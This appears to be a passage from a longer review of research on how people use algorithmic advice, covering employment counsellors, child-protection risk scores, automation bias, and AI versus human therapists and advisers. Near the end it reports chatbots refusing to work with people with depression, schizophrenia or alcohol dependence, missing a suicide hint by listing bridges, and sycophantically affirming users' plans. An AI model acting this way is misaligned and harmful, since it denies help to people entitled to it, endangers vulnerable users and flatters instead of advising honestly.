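The Swedish counsellors received a recommendation without reasons, which made it hard to know when they had information that the algorithm lacked. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested the effect of showing counsellors the reasons. Their experiment ran in a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. An algorithm used 95 features of jobseekers and job centres to rate each new jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In three of the six job centres, chosen at random, they also saw the six features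 that had contributed most to the algorithm's rating.

Wan and colleagues tested whether counsellors would be more confident when these reasons matched their own beliefs. They inferred these beliefs from the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, including age, past long-term unemployment and a welfare payment called social integration income. Showing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four of these seven features were among the algorithm's top six than when none were. The difference was only 0.03 points when they compared the cases with at least four matches to those with up to two.

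Counsellors therefore seem to have treated a familiar reason as confirmation that they were right. This is a mistake because the list shows what influenced the algorithm's rating, and a feature can influence a rating without causing unemployment.

The same thing happened when counsellors overrode the algorithm. They tended to raise the risk rating above the algorithm's for some groups, including non-EU citizens and people who had left school after ninth grade. When they raised a rating, the explanation increased their confidence by 0.27 points more if it listed at least two of the features associated with such increases than if it listed none. An explanation meant to help a counsellor check the algorithm could therefore make her more confident in a stereotype. But the counsellors may have been right about these people's prospects. Wan and colleagues don't report which ratings were more accurate,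 the counsellors' or the algorithm's, or whether the extra confidence led to worse decisions.

The experiment also involved only six job centres. There are just 20 ways to choose three of them, so unusual staff at one or two centres could have affected the results. The statistical tests shuffled individual cases instead of whole centres, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

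Wan and colleagues suggest showing counsellors how past jobseekers fared, so that the counsellors have more accurate beliefs before they judge the algorithm's reasons. Counsellors seldom get this information in their ordinary work. Behncke and colleagues note that Swiss counsellors usually didn't know what happened to people after they left the register, and that some clients stopped coming.

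## Child-protection staff and faulty risk scores

Many employment counsellors ignored algorithms that could have improved their decisions. People can also make the opposite mistake and follow an algorithm that is wrong. Someone who follows every machine will follow a biased AI system as readily as an unbiased one, so it matters whether people can tell good machine advice from bad.

Some of the best evidence comes from an American child-protection hotline, where staff saw wrong risk scores for real families because of a technical fault. Hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator rather than advising families, but like the employment counsellors, they see an algorithm's output and can overrule it. A child may go on being hurt if staff wrongly trust a low score, and a family faces an unnecessary investigation if they wrongly trust a high one.

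### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a hotline worker might do nothing about a report of bruises on a toddler because the family's risk score is low. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. For example, the worker might send an investigator because the score is high, even though the caller complained only that a teenager plays loud music.

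In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both errors as failures of attention. People doing several tasks at once pay less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and training didn't reliably prevent them. An accurate machine can make the problem worse, because someone who checks scores that are right 95 times in 100 will usually find no mistake and may stop checking.

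Time pressure and complicated tasks also make people rely too much on machines, while having to answer for their decisions makes them more careful. Hotline staff have only minutes to decide and hundreds of pieces of data to consider, so they might be prone to automation bias. But most research on automation bias concerns tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a fault, where someone could in principle check the right answer, whereas a risk score is a forecast, and people often distrust machine forecasts.

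### A hotline with the wrong scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its screening tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff used it until the end of 2017. The tool had two statistical models, fitted to the county's records from 2010 to 2014. One predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home, and the other whether someone would report the child again. Both used records of earlier child-protection cases, welfare benefits, crime and mental health.

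The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score for any child in the call. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, it also labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", meaning staff should send an investigator. They could decide against it only with a supervisor's approval.

The glitch was that some database queries wrongly returned zeros. A parent with three earlier reports, for example, might have appeared to have none. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right. By recalculating them later, the researchers could compare what staff saw with what they should have seen. (A correct score here is one that the tool calculated properly, though it is still only a forecast.)

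Staff took notice of the tool. The share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%, but among families with a correct placement score of 18 or more it rose from 58% to 71%. Staff investigated 66% of all calls the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were somewhat more likely to overrule a wrong label but still followed most wrong labels.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

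### How much the staff noticed

A later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, took account of the time of year, the type of allegation and which worker took the call. It confirmed that staff avoided omission errors, but its results on commission errors are less reassuring, because a wrong mandatory label multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 71%. The wrongly labelled calls that staff investigated were less likely than similar calls to lead to services or a reopened case.

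The researchers don't treat the effect on investigations as statistically significant, because its p-value was 0.02 and they had set a threshold of 0.01. But only 41 calls had the wrong label, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The small sample also makes the fall from 66% to 57% weak evidence that staff recognised wrong labels, since the margin of error on the 57% would be about 15 points either way.

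Staff may also have followed the label without believing it, to avoid asking a supervisor or, like the American judges in bail cases, to protect themselves from blame. This would still be deference, but better training in spotting errors wouldn't change it.

The evidence on scores that were too low has a different problem, because the glitch didn't affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at greater risk than other families with the same correct score. Once staff had investigated, the odds that these families' cases led to services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. Staff may have sent an investigator because the callers described something alarming, without realising that the score was wrong.

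This affects how far we can generalise, though it makes no difference to the child. Staff who respond to an alarming call will catch a low score that conflicts with it, but they will miss one that is just as wrong if the call sounds harmless.

The later paper reports that after the tool was introduced, staff investigated 62% of calls involving a Black child and 53% of other calls, a gap of nine percentage points. (These rates are higher than in the first paper, apparently because the two versions selected and counted cases differently.) It also calculates that if the county had investigated the same number of calls strictly in order of the displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. The gap between poorer and richer neighbourhoods would have been 11 points instead of one.

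As with the Swedish employment service, a wider gap doesn't prove bias, because the groups may differ in real risk. But the staff's decisions were more equal across groups than the tool's would have been. Staff overruled the scores about as readily for one group as for another, so the greater equality seems to have come from their use of other information.

### Whether the scores helped children

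In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar tool helped children in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see scores for a random half of the families, and a family that was reported again stayed in its original group.

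The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It was based mostly on the family's history with child protection and ignored race and the new allegation. The teams had learned about these limits beforehand. For example, a child with no history could get a low score after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, but state law still required an investigation. Staff didn't have to look at the scores, but their notes show they did for at least 73% of the children whose scores were available.

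Access to the scores reduced later hospital visits for injuries by 29% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 51%), from 0.21 to 0.15 per child. The researchers also combined five kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which fell by 0.06 standard deviations. Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment hardly changed, but these were rare. The evidence that the tool reduced abuse is therefore indirect, although it is encouraging that visits for cancer and COVID, which abuse wouldn't cause, didn't fall.

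With the scores, the teams investigated about as many families as without them, and they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. But they chose different children within each level of risk. The children they investigated with the scores had more injuries, and the children they didn't investigate came to less harm. In their notes, they also paid more attention to the new allegation, to the other children in the household and to who had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left the team more time to think about everything else.

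So the scores seem to have helped even though staff didn't defer to them much. A rule requiring staff to investigate every high score probably wouldn't have helped further, because the teams were good at recognising which high-scoring children were safe.

The scores also roughly halved the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Without them, the teams investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children. With them, the rates were similar, and there was no measurable increase in harm to the Black children whom the teams did not investigate. This is close to the case in our question, since the machine's advice seems to have corrected a human bias. The staff also avoided disparities for Hispanic and low-income children that, by the researchers' estimates, the algorithm alone would have created.

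The results by race need more evidence, however, because only 3.6% of the children in the trial (about 170) were recorded as Black, and race was unknown for 29%.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that in another trial, in Northampton County, supervisors who saw a risk score used more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. These supervisors seem to have followed high scores more than the Colorado teams did. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, perhaps partly because children in foster care were no longer at home. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

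In Allegheny County, the tool's effect on racial disparities is disputed. Fogliato and colleagues found no change after the county introduced it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined the same tool, and an earlier version of the paper found that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. The two teams used different statistical comparisons. Two of the second team's three members had worked on contract for the county, which is a reason to want an independent check.

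### How to measure appropriate reliance

The hotline records contain only the staff's final decisions, so we can't tell whether a high score persuaded a worker or she had already decided. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* by recording people's decisions before and after they saw the AI's advice, as weight-of-advice experiments do with numerical estimates. If the first decision differs from the advice and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes: the person keeps or changes the decision, and is right or wrong to do so.

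| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise how well someone uses the advice:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

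relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a hotline worker is initially wrong and the tool is right in 20 calls, and she changes her mind in 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 12 / 20 = 0.6. In another 10 calls she is initially right and the tool is wrong, and she keeps her decision in 7. Her relative self-reliance is 7 / 10 = 0.7, and in the other 3 calls she over-relies on the tool. Only a worker who can tell good advice from bad would score highly on both measures, because always following the tool gives an AI reliance of 1 but a self-reliance of 0, and always ignoring it reverses those scores.

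### When human and machine biases combine

Von Felten and colleagues used these measures to study a biased AI. They asked 46 British adults to decide from a list of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants knew that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each judged 60 cases with the help of a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases, and 60 with a model trained mostly on dengue, which therefore diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

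Participants seem to have sensed that something was wrong with the biased AI. Their relative AI reliance averaged 0.12 with the biased AI and 0.55 with the balanced one, while their relative self-reliance was 0.75 with the biased AI and 0.58 with the balanced one. They were better at rejecting the biased AI's bad advice, but they also rejected nearly all of its good advice.

The AI's advice still influenced participants. The balanced AI's advice made them less likely to choose dengue, while the biased AI's advice made them more likely to. As the trials went on, participants using the biased AI also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, while those using the balanced AI chose it less often.

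The researchers describe this as a combination of two biases. The human bias is base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. When a person who tends to forget that dengue is rare uses an AI that keeps diagnosing it, each makes the other's error less likely to be corrected. A balanced AI would instead remind the person that most patients have a more common illness.

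The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Participants chose dengue less often than colds before they got any advice, so they weren't ignoring its rarity to begin with. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. The patients in the biased version were also probably more likely to have dengue, because a model that nearly always diagnoses dengue is mostly right about patients who have it.

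### Advice biased against a group

If a person and a machine are biased against the same group, the person may be especially willing to follow the machine. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments that tested for this tendency, which they call selective adherence, and for ordinary automation bias. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* summarises their research.

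Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against the idea that people trust machines more than human experts, but they could still have trusted both too much.

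The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a minority with a bad reputation would perform poorly. The effect was the same whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. So people seem to use advice to support their prejudices, but they may be no more likely to use a machine's advice this way than a colleague's.

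The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when dealing with childcare benefits. The scandal had probably made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, we can infer little from the result about how they behave when the subject isn't in the news.

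In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) made the advice itself biased. Their 260 participants, most of them in Germany and with no experience of human resources, helped fill two jobs. For each job, they saw eight applicants with scores out of 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm, and could change any score. For half the participants, the algorithm gave applicants with Turkish names about ten points less than equally qualified applicants with German names, and never chose them as finalists.

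When asked directly, 41% of those who saw the biased scores said the algorithm favoured Germans. But 12% of those who saw unbiased scores said the same, so perhaps only a third of those who saw the biased scores had noticed the bias.

Participants changed the biased scores slightly more than the unbiased ones, by an average of 12 points compared with 9. They raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the German ones. Relative to their changes to the unbiased scores, this closed only about four points of the ten-point gap. With a human checking its scores, a biased algorithm would therefore still have put Mehmet well behind Michael.

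The evidence for selective adherence was weak. People with more negative feelings about Turks were less likely to report a bias, but this analysis included the half of the participants who had no bias to report. Only one of the six correlations between attitudes and the size of the changes was significant.

### Why the hotline staff caught more errors

The hotline staff had much better information than the participants in these experiments. They heard the call and could open the original records, which contained the history that the tool had missed. The German participants had a photograph and a few lines about each applicant, and a strong candidate could differ from a weak one by a single job title. Many of the hotline staff had also made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records themselves.

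De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of reasons might have exposed the glitch, because staff would have seen a zero where they knew of earlier reports. But it might also have persuaded them that they no longer needed to open the records.

The type of error probably mattered as much as the people reviewing it. A low score for a child in obvious danger conflicts with the call itself, so a worker can reject it without looking at any other case. But people can detect bias against a group, like that of the student's counsellor, only by comparing similar cases. Most of the German participants missed the pattern even with all eight applicants on one page, and hotline staff deal with families one at a time. Their success with the glitch therefore doesn't show that they would notice if a tool scored Black families slightly too high.

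A school counsellor would probably notice if an AI system recommended basic maths for a student with top marks, but not if it were slightly too cautious about every student from a poor family. He might miss more of its errors if he had never advised students without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same doubt about hotline staff who started work after the tool arrived and so learned to read families' records with a score attached.

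## AI therapists compared with human therapists

Hotline workers and employment counsellors act as intermediaries between an AI system and the person its output is about, but someone seeking therapy can type a problem into a chatbot and read the reply directly. Most AI therapists that researchers have tested are language models such as ChatGPT.

Therapy also differs from advice on courses or jobs because feeling understood is part of what helps. The same words may help a patient less if she thinks nobody meant them. We need to know both how good an AI's replies are and how much lower people rate them because they come from an AI. Experimenters can separate the two by hiding who wrote a reply, or by keeping the words the same and changing the stated author.

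### When readers don't know the author

Readers mostly prefer AI replies when they don't know who wrote them. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions from a public website where licensed therapists answer strangers, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 150 American adults who rated the answers weren't told that AI was involved. They rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support and being "respectful, accepting, and not judging". Twenty-three licensed therapists also tended to rate the models' answers higher.

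Other comparisons had similar results. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed clinicians rated the AI's replies to letters from a newspaper advice column at least as highly as the expert's. Healio (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's replies to therapy vignettes beat therapists' replies by a very large margin (d = 1.63).

But these were single written replies, and answering a stranger on a message board is different from spending an hour with a patient. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, a preprint, compared 103 simulated sessions in which AI-generated characters played the clients. The AI therapists used more words than the human therapists and took fewer turns. Inexperienced raters couldn't reliably tell which therapist was the AI, but raters with experience of therapy could, and they disliked it. A long, polished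 answer may impress someone who reads it once, but a therapist who talks at length all session leaves the client little room to speak.

### The same words from a different author

*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain swapped the labels on therapy transcripts. Eighty-four graduate students of clinical psychology read excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three written by a customised version of ChatGPT. They rated the excerpts from 1 to 5 for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness.

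The students first rated the excerpts without labels, and ChatGPT's scored higher on all three qualities. The researchers then presented ChatGPT's excerpts as human and the human ones as ChatGPT's. The students again gave higher scores to ChatGPT's excerpts, which they now believed were human. Finally, the researchers revealed who had written each excerpt, and the human ones scored higher on all three qualities.

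The swap proves little by itself, because the students had already preferred ChatGPT's excerpts when there were no labels. The last phase is better evidence, since the students reversed their original preference once they knew the true authors. But by then they had also learned that the researchers had misled them, and they were training to be therapists themselves. Either fact might have made them more generous to the human therapists.

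In *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, Blake, Berman and Solomon had 300 participants listen to two recordings with the same content. A human therapist made both, but the researchers described one as AI generated. Participants thought the therapist described as human was more empathetic and offered more credible treatment, and they had higher hopes for its success. Hearing both recordings made the label easy to compare, which may have made its effect larger than it would be for someone who meets only one therapist.

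The quality of a reply and people's beliefs about who wrote it seem to have separate effects that add together. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants rated replies from a medical forum. They found the chatbot's replies more empathetic than the physicians', and found any reply more empathetic if they believed a physician had written it. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that participants thought a physician had written.

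An honest clinic can't present an AI's words as a human's, so its patients would choose between AI and human replies that are truthfully labelled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an earlier experiment that made this comparison. People felt equally heard by both, because the AI wrote better replies but labelling them as AI cancelled the advantage.

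### Why a machine can seem judgemental

Sezgin Ayabakan, Ryan Raimi and their colleagues found that people see chatbots as more judgmental than human professionals and are less willing to confide in them. The researchers had expected the reverse, as many people do, because a machine can't look down on a patient. Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025) describes their four experiments, each with between 290 and 1,105 participants. Everyone in an experiment saw the same conversation with a patient, but the researchers told some participants that the patient was talking to a human professional and others that it was a chatbot.

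Participants thought the chatbot was more judgemental, which made them less willing to use the service, disclose information to it and follow its recommendations.

TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* reports nearly 2,000 participants in total and calls the result overwhelming, which is probably an overstatement. Neither account gives the size of the difference, and in the largest experiment even a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations would have been statistically significant.

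The researchers also interviewed 41 people to find out what they meant. They usually meant that the chatbot reached conclusions about the patient too quickly, without understanding what her life was like, and seldom that it disapproved of her. A human who says that loneliness must be hard has probably been lonely, but Raimi told TechTarget that the same remark from a chatbot rings hollow.

Patients may fear being labelled hastily as well as being despised. This weakens the idea that people confide in machines because machines don't judge, which assumes that patients fear only contempt. For example, a woman who drinks alone most evenings may be confident that a chatbot won't despise her, but still expect it to label her an alcoholic after two messages. If that bothers her as much as contempt would, she has no more reason to confide in the chatbot than in a therapist.

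Impartiality may not be enough to attract people to an adviser. In the 2022 hiring experiments, participants expected a computer program to be more impartial than a manager. But an impartial adviser can still be judgemental if it jumps to conclusions about everyone equally.

Still, these participants were watching someone else's conversation and did not have to confide anything themselves. People who avoid therapists because they fear contempt may react differently, and an average over the general public could hide their reactions. Research on actual disclosure is more favourable to AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises research in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

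The wording of the replies doesn't seem to be the problem either. Readers in the study by Wang and colleagues didn't know who had written each answer, and they found the models' answers less judgmental than the therapists'.

### Whom people would rather ask

People's preference for a human depends partly on the problem. Zhang and Lian (2025) ran two studies on a Chinese survey website with 477 people, most in their early twenties. In the first, some participants imagined asking a Mr Wang for help after their partner of three years had left them. Others asked him what exposure therapy is (a treatment in which patients gradually face what they fear). Mr Wang was presented as either a human or an AI, but ChatGPT had written all his answers.

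Participants then rated how willing they were to accept the answer and keep talking to him, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Problem | Human counsellor | AI counsellor | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break-up | 5.58 | 5.01 | 0.53 |
| What exposure therapy is | 5.91 | 5.68 | 0.26 |

The human scored higher for both problems, but only the difference for the break-up was statistically significant. People may still have preferred the human for the factual question. The contrast between the two problems could also be chance, based on a rough calculation from the averages (p ≈ 0.14), but the second study found the same pattern with 180 new participants, which makes it more believable. That study attributed the preference for the human on emotional problems to trust, both in the counsellor's competence and in the emotional connection.

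The pattern fits the framework of Lu and his co-authors, since a break-up calls for attention to the individual, unlike a request to explain exposure therapy. But explaining exposure therapy is barely counselling. The student's choice of maths course falls between the two, because she needs a judgement about herself but not much comfort. Even for a break-up, the AI's average rating of 5.01 was on the willing side of the scale.

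People can like an AI's answers without wanting it as their therapist. After their participants had rated the answers, Wang and colleagues asked whom they would go to with a mental-health question. Most preferred a human therapist (the paper gives both 74% and 76%), about 9% moderately preferred a language model, and nobody strongly preferred one. Although the therapists tended to rate the models' answers higher, 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a model for the kind of advice a patient gets in a session.

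Yet more than 40% of the 150 adults said they were likely to use a language model for their own mental-health questions. A person can prefer a therapist and still ask a chatbot when no therapist is available, so surveys that make people choose between them understate how many will take advice from both. But the preference for humans also extends to help behind the scenes. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports that 201 adults significantly preferred therapy in which AI didn't assist with the communication at all.

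In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined an event such as finding that their father had died, then picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They received a reply that the chosen source had really written, and rated it. Each participant did this 16 or 20 times.

In the first three experiments, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. Student research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two experiments. In the third, trained crisis responders and people whom judges had rated as highly empathetic wrote them, and the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points.

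These participants had many chances to notice that they liked the AI's replies better, and they still leaned towards humans, though they chose the AI's reply about four times in ten. Their preference for humans was much weaker than the one people stated in the survey by Wang and colleagues, perhaps because picking a card doesn't commit anyone to a course of therapy.

### A trial with real patients

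Few of the participants so far were in treatment. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested the effect of the label on patients. They offered 263 adults with social anxiety a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients examine their anxious beliefs and practise facing what they fear. Some patients had to wait, some took the course alone, and the remaining 176 took it with written feedback on their exercises about once a week.

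A human therapist wrote the feedback for half of these patients, and an OpenAI model wrote it for the other half. A psychologist checked each of the model's messages before sending it and changed none of them. Within each group, the researchers told half the patients that their feedback came from a human and the other half that it came from an AI, so they misled half of all the patients. Every patient had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them.

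Before the trial, 74% of applicants thought feedback from a human would be more credible, and 14% thought feedback from an AI would be. But whether patients were told that their feedback came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference to their recovery. On the main measure, a questionnaire that scores social anxiety from 0 to 68, patients who were told that an AI wrote their feedback finished 0.7 points lower than those who were told a human did (95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 4.1 points higher). The label also didn't detectably change how patients rated their working relationship with the therapist. When the researchers offered to reveal the true source at the end, only about a fifth of patients wanted to know.

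These results don't establish that the label is harmless. The study had 263 patients instead of the planned 480, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The patients also only partly believed the label. On a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), those in the "human" groups averaged 46.5 and those in the "AI" groups 26.5.

The most serious difficulty is that patients who received feedback improved no more than patients who took the course alone. If the feedback did little for them, doubts about who wrote it could hardly have done much harm. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show whether the AI's feedback was as good as the therapists'. The estimated difference was 1.15 points in the therapists' favour, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a meaningful disadvantage for the AI.

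### Bias in the replies

None of these studies tested whether the AI or the human therapists treated some groups worse than others. Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) tested this for GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in *Can AI Relate*. They collected posts from mental-health forums on Reddit, had GPT-4 reply to some of them, and scored the replies with software trained to detect empathy.

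GPT-4's replies scored 2–15% lower when the poster seemed to be Black, and 5–17% lower when the poster seemed to be Asian, than when the poster seemed white or gave no indication of race, depending on GPT-4's instructions. Reddit users' replies showed a similar gap, scoring about 11% lower for Black posters and 12% lower for Asian posters than for white ones. So GPT-4 was biased, but perhaps no more than the Reddit users were.

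Posts from different groups also differ in topic, however, and some topics may draw warmer replies regardless of who is writing. To control for this, the researchers took 11 posts that didn't indicate the writer's race or sex and added a clue, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman". GPT-4 and people recruited online then replied to each version. Across the versions, GPT-4's average empathy score ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, while the humans' ranged from 0.34 to 0.54.

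By this fairer test, GPT-4's replies varied less with race and sex than the humans' did. Some of the variation in the human replies was probably noise, since different people wrote them. And an added phrase can't reproduce how someone writes, so GPT-4 might still respond less warmly to a dialect, for example. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, concluded in MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* that the models were generally less affected than humans by clues to a poster's identity but still didn't treat groups equally.

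A patient choosing for herself might care less about the gap between groups than about the treatment she would get. GPT-4's lowest average empathy score was 0.47, for posts by a self-described Black woman. This was still higher than the humans' average of 0.42 for the original posts, where they knew nothing about the poster. But the humans were Reddit users and online workers, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4 would compare with a trained therapist.

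AI therapists can also be biased against people because of their illness. The University of Minnesota's *New research shows AI chatbots should not replace your therapist* (2025) describes tests in which AI models showed stigma towards people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and often refused to work with them. Someone dependent on alcohol would therefore have some reason to fear that a chatbot would judge them.

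In the same research, licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time and therapy chatbots less than 60% of the time. For example, when a user mentioned losing his job and asked about tall bridges in New York, several chatbots listed bridges and missed the hint of suicide. The comparison measured appropriate replies in general, so we can't infer from it whether the therapists held less stigma than the chatbots.

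Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures don't show how an AI therapist would treat a patient in 2026. Newer models aren't necessarily fairer. Gabriel and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies were less empathetic than GPT-3.5's. The 2026 audit of AI school counsellors also found wide differences between models, so a clinic would have to test the system it planned to use. Ideally, it would send the same messages to the AI and the clinic's therapists, changing only the patient's description.

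### Whether less bias would make up for the label

If a clinic ran this test and found that its AI was less biased than its therapists, telling patients about the therapists' bias could in principle offset much of the effect of the AI label. Judging by the break-up scenario in the study by Zhang and Lian, that label lowers people's willingness to consult an AI about emotional problems by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments by Wang and Dietvorst, learning that a doctor or judge was biased reduced opposition to his consulting an AI by roughly as much. But those participants were deciding whether a professional should consult an AI, and patients may feel differently about losing the professional altogether.

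A low-bias score also doesn't answer people's complaint that a chatbot can't understand them, since a chatbot that understood nobody would pass a test of equal treatment. Most patients would therefore probably still want the human counsellor, even if they accepted the clinic's figures.

The exceptions are likely to be patients who have felt misunderstood by therapists because of their race, sex or illness, since they experience bias as a lack of understanding. A Black woman whose therapist has blamed her distress on her temper has little reason to believe that a human will see her as an individual, so she might prefer the AI, as the women who applied for the web developer job seem to have done. This is a guess, because the label experiments compared an AI with a human therapist whom participants had no particular reason to think biased.

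Many other patients may not need much persuading. When Hlynsson and colleagues asked their patients which source of feedback they would choose, 49% wanted a human, 37% had no preference and 13% wanted an AI. Evidence that the AI is less biased could lead patients with no preference to choose it, if they heard the evidence before they chose.

They would also need to know that the AI was safe. A chatbot that gave every suicidal patient the same list of bridges would be dangerous even though it showed no bias between groups. A patient would be right to choose a somewhat biased therapist instead.

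## Everyday personal advice from chatbots and from people

People who have quarrelled with a sister or are thinking of leaving a job usually ask a friend or, increasingly, a chatbot for advice rather than book a therapist. Stanford University (2026) reports that almost a third of American teenagers use AI for "serious conversations" instead of talking to other people.

These requests invite sycophancy, a kind of bias that the audits of AI school counsellors didn't measure. A sycophantic adviser tends to affirm what the person asking already thinks or wants. This is a bias because the error is always towards the person's own view, even if the adviser treats men and women alike. People tend to like being agreed with, so they may trust a sycophantic adviser because of its bias.

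### A decision about £97

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a current chatbot with human advisers in live conversations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize to keep and how much to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out any winner's decision.

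The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss the decision in a text chat with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide alone. Both kinds of adviser got similar instructions. People with an adviser were told truthfully which kind they had, and they named a provisional amount before the chat. The final sample of 572 included about 150 human advisers, so roughly 420 people made a decision about the money.

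| Result in the experiment by Maier and colleagues | Chatbot | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Rationality (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| Chats in which the adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% |
| Chats in which the adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% |
| Average amount suggested, if any | £36.7 | £35.9 |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 |

The differences in trustworthiness (d = 0.92) and rationality (d = 0.98) were large, but the donations didn't differ significantly from each other or from the £30.4 people gave when they decided alone.

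This doesn't prove that the chatbot had no effect. Judging by the reported test statistics, it could have reduced donations by up to £10 compared with no advice, or increased them by up to £1. The evidence that chatbot and human advice had the same effect is somewhat stronger. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as likely if the two had the same effect as if they differed.

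The human advisers were also easy to beat. They were strangers who wrote an average of 65 words per chat, compared with the chatbot's 525. They also gave facts about the charity or reasons for their suggestions less often. A friend would probably have earned more trust. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed their adviser was human, but the results for donations and trust were the same among those who did.

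### Trusting an adviser without following it

The suggested amounts partly explain why so much extra trust had so little effect. When the advisers named a figure, the chatbot's average was within a pound of the humans', so following either would have led to about the same donation. People don't seem to have followed either very closely, since they gave about £10 less than the average suggestion. (Many advisers never named an amount, so this comparison is rough.)

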